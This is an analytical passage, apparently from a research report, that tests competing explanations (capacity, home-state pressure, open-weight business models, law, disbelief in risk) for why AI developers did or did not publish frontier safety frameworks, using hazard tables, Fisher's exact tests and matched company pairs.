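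New cases could help to tell the explanations apart:

| Case to watch | If release strategy matters | If nationality matters |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers with closed leading models, such as ByteDance | They publish before Chinese rivals with open models | They wait as long as those rivals |
| American developers with open leading models, such as the one that Reflection AI plans | They publish later than closed American rivals | They publish at about the same time |
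| Alibaba after Qwen4-Max | It publishes soon, ahead of Chinese rivals that stay open | It continues to wait |

The American case is useful only while the developer is below California's thresholds, since the law would otherwise require it to publish.

A change in Chinese policy would be a larger test. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have expected since early 2025 that Beijing would force a more closed approach, yet the open releases continued. If it did, many companies would change their release strategy at once while remaining Chinese. If many of them then published frameworks, that would suggest that open weights had been the obstacle, unless the same order also required companies to explain how they manage risk.

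Internal records would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. A draft framework that a company abandoned because its staff objected to limits on publishing weights would directly support the argument. No open-weight developer has released such a draft or publicly given its release strategy as the reason for not publishing a framework.

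## Capacity, home-state pressure and business model compared

Nobody can yet separate the effect of open release from that of the Chinese state, and the other explanations are similarly hard to separate. Most of the developers that published early were rich and American and kept their models mainly closed, so their frameworks are consistent with almost any explanation. More useful evidence comes from developers with an unusual mix of traits and from the dates of publication.

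### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: some developers lack the money or specialists for a framework | Larger and better-staffed developers publish first | Funding, staff and number of safety specialists | Small developers that publish early, and rich ones that never do |
| Home-state pressure: developers do what their own government demands or rewards | Developers in one country act alike, and change course when their government does | Dated requests, laws, export rules and official statements | Developers in one country that split |
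| Business model: a framework costs more for a developer that depends on open weights | Open-weight developers publish later or not at all | How the developer releases its best models, and what it earns money from | Open-weight developers that publish on time, and closed ones that don't publish |

An analyst should base these measurements on data from before a company published its framework. Otherwise, a company that hired safety specialists to write its framework will seem to have published it because it already had them.

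The explanations also differ in how well they account for timing. A company's nationality never changes and its release strategy rarely does, so these traits may explain why it published late but not why it published in a particular week. Government deadlines and the work needed to write a framework do change, so the chance that a company without a framework will publish one in a given week should change with them.

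### The hazard in each period

The first row uses the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 as a stand-in for the leading developers. The second row starts with the thirteen original Seoul signatories that had no framework. Later rows add the companies that signed afterwards, plus DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI's draft counts as a framework from 10 February 2025. The periods differ in length, so the last column gives the constant monthly rate that would add up to each period's hazard.

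| Period | Waiting at the start | Published | Hazard | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 to 20 May 2024 | 7 | 3 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 43% | 7% |
| 21 May 2024 to 2 February 2025 | 13 | 1 (Naver) | 8% | 1% |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | 17 | 6 (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI) | 35% | Eight days only |
| 11 February to 31 December 2025 | 11 | 1 (Nvidia) | 9% | 1% |
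| 1 January to 3 December 2026 | 10 | 1 (DeepSeek) | 10% | 1% |

The first row starts on the day Anthropic published, so it was bound to contain at least one publication. Without Anthropic, two of six companies published, or about 5% a month, which is still well above the rate in the months after Seoul. Magic isn't in the table because it may have signed only after publishing. Adding it to the second row would raise that row's hazard to 14%.

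Publications still spike at the deadline even if some of the individual dates are wrong. If xAI, Cohere and Amazon all published slightly late, the hazard (the share of companies yet to publish that did so) falls to 18% (3 of 17) for those eight days and rises to 29% (4 of 14) for the next period. Even then, more companies published in those eight days than in the previous eight months.

The 2026 figure is much less certain because the last dated check for six of the ten developers is from December 2025. Censoring those six at that point would leave four developers, including DeepSeek, and give a hazard of 25%.

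The table is evidence against the simplest version of the capacity explanation. Writing a framework became easier as examples and templates appeared. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, the hazard, meaning the rate at which the remaining companies published, should have risen after the deadline, but it fell. Part of the fall is selection, because the keenest companies had already published. However, this also suggests that the remaining companies were reluctant, which templates would not change.

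The spike in publications is better evidence of government pressure in general than of *home-state* pressure. Britain and South Korea obtained the promise to publish, and France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, but the six companies that published in the last eight days before it came from the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

### Early and late adopters

In a 1983 study, sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found a related pattern in how American cities adopted civil-service reform, which replaced political patronage with rules such as hiring by examination. Cities that adopted it before 1915 seem to have been solving their own problems, and a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt the reform. Later cities adopted it because people had come to see it as part of proper city government, and a city's characteristics no longer predicted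 much. Where a state required the reform, cities adopted it quickly whatever their own needs.

The motives of AI developers fit this account fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI had staff working on catastrophic risk before anyone asked for a framework, while Microsoft and G42 attributed theirs to a promise made to governments. If later adopters mainly want to look responsible, their frameworks should also commit them to less. METR's tally of framework contents matches that prediction, since the first three publishers all set conditions for halting both development and deployment, but only three of the next nine did.

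The pattern of spread fits the legitimacy explanation less well. A practice that is gaining legitimacy should attract more adopters as it becomes normal, but the chance that a developer without a framework would publish one in a given month fell to about 1% just when a dozen companies had made frameworks look normal.

Company traits also continued to predict which developers published frameworks. Wang and colleagues list six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, at the end of 2024: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had no framework on 3 February 2025, but all three published one within eight days, compared with only three of the other fourteen developers.

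In Tolbert and Zucker's study, state laws made cities adopt a reform they might otherwise have avoided, but California wrote its law after the companies it covers had published their frameworks. The study therefore helps explain why early and late publishers acted, but it is a poor guide to which developers would follow.

### Did American developers publish more often?

By December 2025, METR had listed frameworks from nine of the eleven American signatories and three of the nine others. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap at least this large would occur if the twelve frameworks were assigned at random among the twenty companies.

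There are 125,970 ways to choose twelve companies from twenty. In 4,620 of them exactly nine of the twelve are American, in 396 ten are, and in 9 all eleven American companies are included:

(4,620 + 396 + 9) / 125,970 = 4.0%

This one-sided result counts only gaps in favour of the American companies. The two-sided result, which also counts the 3,135 equally or less likely outcomes in the other direction, is 6.5%. The two-sided figure is safer unless the analyst predicted an American lead before seeing the data.

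| Data | American developers | Others | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, METR's index around March 2025 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 9.5% | 17% |
| Signatories, December 2025 | 9 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| The same without the three Chinese companies | 9 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 21% | 28% |
| The same twenty, with Google DeepMind counted as British | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8.5% | 17% |
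| Signatories plus DeepSeek and Alibaba, December 2026 | 9 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 4.0% | 8.0% |

The result changes a lot depending on how a single company is classified. The first two rows differ only on Nvidia, which the older copy of METR's index still listed as not having published a framework. Google DeepMind belongs to an American group but has its headquarters in London, and counting it as British doubles the one-sided figure.

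The last row adds Alibaba as well as DeepSeek because adding a non-signatory only when it publishes would bias the comparison. It also assumes that no other developer in the test published a first framework during 2026. DeepSeek's publication narrows the gap between the two groups only slightly, from 48 percentage points to 45.

Among signatories, 82% of American companies published frameworks, against 50% of the six that were neither American nor Chinese. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. But six companies are too few for the test to detect a difference of that size reliably, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of nationality outside the Chinese companies.

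Much of the apparent American lead comes from the low publication rate among Chinese companies. In December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, compared with twelve of the other seventeen, a gap that chance would produce 4.9% of the time. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba a year later makes the Chinese figure one of five and raises the one-sided probability to 6.7%. Both percentages overstate the strength of the evidence, because the idea of separating Chinese companies from the rest came from the results themselves.

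### Why a full regression would not settle it

A regression estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per explanatory variable. The thirteen publications here would therefore support only one variable, and there are at least three explanations to compare.

The traits also overlap too closely. The next table groups the twenty developers from the release-strategy comparison by home country and gives the share of each group known to have published a safety framework by December 2026. It leaves out IBM and Samsung.

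| Home country | Mainly open | Mixed | Mainly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 6 of 7 |
| China | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | No developers |
| Elsewhere | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Seven of the eight mainly closed developers are American, and the table has no mainly closed Chinese developer. An analyst running a regression would have to assume that closed release has the same effect in China as elsewhere, which is part of what they want to find out. Within the United States, release strategy makes no visible difference, although the comparison includes only two mainly open developers, Meta and Nvidia.

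The effect of capacity is also hard to isolate. Frontier Model Forum membership is a rough proxy for capacity, because the six members include the richest developers. All six had published by December 2025, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. A gap at least that large would occur by chance only 2.4% of the time (4.2% in a two-sided test), which is a stronger result than the one for nationality. But all six members are American, and the forum may also attract companies that already care about safety or teach its members how to write a framework. Among American signatories alone, all six members had published, compared with three of the five non-members, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 18% of the time.

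When every member of a group has published a framework, a standard logistic regression also has no finite estimate of the group's effect, because a larger estimate always fits the data better. Other methods give one, but with so little data it depends heavily on the method.

The signatories selected themselves, and more advanced statistics wouldn't fix that. The companies also shared a deadline and copied one another's documents, so they aren't twenty independent cases.

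### Developers that share a government

Comparing two developers in the same country holds much of the state's influence constant. Four pairs ended differently:

| Country | Published | No framework known | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute | City, signing date, openly released models | G42 is a commercial group with American suppliers, while the institute is a research centre |
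| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | Signing date | Samsung is far larger and wrote about AI on its own devices |
| United States | Magic | IBM | Both signed | Magic is a start-up aiming to automate AI research |
| China | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Known for open weights, never signed | Alibaba is far larger and has a cloud business |

The two Emirati developers are the most closely matched pair. Neither their home state nor open release easily explains the difference between them, since both factors are roughly the same for each. The most obvious remaining explanation is G42's dependence on American chips and partners. That would still be political pressure, but from a foreign government and foreign companies. Capacity is a weaker explanation because others could also get the kind of outside help G42 had.

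In **South Korea**, Naver and Samsung both signed commitments at a summit their own government co-hosted, but only Naver published a framework. Samsung had more money, so if capacity were the explanation, Samsung would have been more likely to publish. The kind of model each company built explains the difference better. Naver called its main model a frontier model, while Samsung's document covers models small enough to run on a phone.

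The smaller company was also the one that published a framework in the American and Chinese pairs. So the non-publishers did not lack money, though they may have lacked specialists. A start-up whose founders expect to build dangerous AI may know more about the subject than a much larger firm that does not expect to build it.

These pairs can show only that a shared government isn't enough to produce the same result.

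If an analyst compares only developers that share a home state but behaved differently, home-state pressure can never appear to be the cause. That explanation predicts that developers from the same state will behave alike, as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did. Nine of the eleven American signatories also behaved like one another.

### What the Chinese state asked for

China is the strongest case for home-state pressure, because its developers were slow to publish frameworks whether or not they had signed the Seoul commitments. A lack of testing is unlikely to explain the delay. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, released test results in July 2025 for fifteen models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, with two in other categories.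 It has kept most of its reported results anonymous. The tests may have covered everyday harms more than severe ones, but they show that CAICT could test models for safety without telling the public which company had done badly.

The Chinese state also gave developers little reason to write their own limits. The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis found China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to assess or publish risks according to a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for passively deferring to regulation, which didn't require them to publish a framework.

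Official language in China changed before DeepSeek published. In September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Its principles include preventing loss of control. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development and raises the question of whether progress could outrun human foresight and control. The framework also has appendices on grading risks and managing AI agents.

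If official silence had been the main obstacle, several companies should have published frameworks once it ended. By 3 December, only DeepSeek was known to have done so, but the others had been free to speak for less than three months, which is too short a time to judge. So far, the state's role better explains why Chinese developers as a group were late than why DeepSeek went first.

### Mistral and the summit in its own country

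Mistral published no safety framework, even though pressure from its home state should have been likely to work. It had signed the commitments in Seoul, the deadline was the opening of a summit in Paris, and missing the deadline risked embarrassing the French government.

France may have wanted a successful national AI company more than it wanted a safety framework from Mistral. The home-state pressure explanation could still fit this case, because such pressure includes what a government rewards. But if publication is taken as proof that a government applied pressure, and non-publication as proof that it wanted something else, no case can count against the explanation. Testing it would require evidence from before the deadline of what French officials asked Mistral to do, and no such request is known.

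It is hard to believe that Mistral lacked the capacity to write a framework, at least by late 2026. On 6 October it introduced Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and claimed that it led open models in cybersecurity. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that governments and corporate users tested the model for about three weeks before Mistral released the weights. A company that can organise this could also write down which test results would make it delay a release. Mistral's capacity in February 2025 is less clear, but Magic and Cohere managed to publish frameworks by then or within a day of it.

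Business model is a better explanation for Mistral. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told reporters that he was "not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist" and that nobody can contain access to a model once it is released. He presented this as protecting users from being cut off, but it is also why a framework would restrict Mistral more than a closed competitor.

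That argument doesn't explain everything Mistral left undone. The G7's Hiroshima Process invites developers to answer a public questionnaire about their safety practices, and answering it doesn't oblige them to withhold any weights. The Future of Life Institute found no submission from Mistral by June 2026. Meta and xAI hadn't submitted one either, but both have frameworks.

### Late signers of the White House commitments

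Wang and colleagues' study of the sixteen companies that made the earlier White House commitments helps to test whether companies that join later do less. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits staff access to model weights. Two researchers scored each company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores at first, and the whole team settled the rest.

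The average score was 53%, from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple. Earlier signatories did better:

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

(The September average doesn't match the individual scores listed in the paper. It would if Adobe's score were 50.0% instead of the listed 36.7%, and so would the overall average. With the listed score, the September average is 42.9%.)

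Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. They suggest that the first group's business practices matched the commitments better. That is plausible, because several of the September companies mostly don't develop models and had little to report about protecting weights.

The kind of company may matter more than when it signed. Six of the seven July signatories were Frontier Model Forum members, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. The study therefore only weakly supports the idea that late signers joined for appearances.

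Its scores can still be compared with what companies did next. Seven of the sixteen had also signed in Seoul by February 2025 but had no framework at the end of 2024, so their scores came before the outcome:

| Company | White House score | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 73.3% | By the deadline |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Probably by the deadline |
| Meta | 66.7% | By the deadline |
| IBM | 53.3% | None by METR's count |
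| Nvidia | 50.0% | Probably just after the deadline |
| Cohere | 43.4% | Probably by the deadline |
| Inflection | 36.7% | None known |

The four companies that probably met the deadline averaged 62.5%, compared with 46.7% for the other three. Companies that had disclosed more about one promise were somewhat more likely to keep the next one on time, with Cohere as the exception. Capacity could explain this, since the top three are also the largest AI spenders in the table apart from Nvidia, but a general willingness to disclose could explain it equally well.

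The Seoul signatories show a similar but smaller difference. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, compared with two of the four that joined later. Those two, Magic and Nvidia, are American, while the other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. The date of signing may again only reflect something else about the companies.

### Legal coverage and disbelief

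**Legal coverage**, the explanation that developers publish when a law applies to them, fits poorly with the order of events. All twelve developers on METR's list had published a first framework before either the European or the Californian duties began. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above the EU's compute threshold. Their developers, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, had all published at least a draft before the duties applied.

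The AI Act existed before the Paris deadline, so companies may have thought a framework was worth having in anticipation of the Act's requirements. That doesn't explain why so many frameworks appeared in one week of February. The Act is also vague, CSET notes, about how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code that filled in the details wasn't final until July 2025.

The law may matter more in explaining why Mistral has not published a framework. By the usual estimate of training compute, Large 4 would cross the EU threshold if it was trained on more than about 34 trillion tokens, a fifth more than GLM-5 used. If it crossed the threshold, Mistral may have written a framework that only the regulator can read, and explanations for why it never wrote one would not apply.

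Disbelief in severe risk is a simpler reason not to publish, and it fits Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks. But public alarm doesn't predict publication on its own. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and his company still had no framework eight months later. The Future of Life Institute found no signatures from the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the first three developers to publish. Signing is an imperfect measure of belief, since executives may believe the danger is real but oppose a ban.

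Disbelief in the risk is also a circular explanation when the only evidence that a company doubts the risk is its missing framework. Private messages or budgets from before the decision would be a better test, but for most of these companies no such records are public.

### Which cases each explanation fits

| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Frontier Model Forum members, all of which published by the deadline | Magic and Cohere, which were small and published; IBM, Samsung and Alibaba, which are large and didn't |
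| Home-state pressure | The late Chinese developers, and possibly Naver | Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute; DeepSeek's lead over its Chinese rivals |
| Business model | Mistral, and the slower publication of open-weight developers generally | Meta, G42 and DeepSeek, which published; Inflection, which was closed and didn't |
| Legal coverage | Later compliance documents, and possibly DeepSeek | The first frameworks of all twelve developers on METR's list |
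| Disbelief | Mistral | Z.ai |

Capacity best explains how quickly companies published when they already intended to. The largest developers could finish a detailed document by a fixed date, while xAI produced only a draft. Capacity is a poor explanation for why other companies published nothing.

Home-state pressure would have to work differently in different countries to explain which developers published frameworks. In China it may have discouraged developers from publishing limits, while in South Korea it may have encouraged Naver to publish early. The American government did not ask for a framework in its 2023 commitments. An explanation that varies this much is hard to test with six countries, two of which had only one signatory each.

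A developer's business model best explains the content of its framework, followed by delay in publishing one, and then refusal to publish. If this explanation is right and Mistral ever publishes a framework, it will tie its limits to rival open models, as DeepSeek did.
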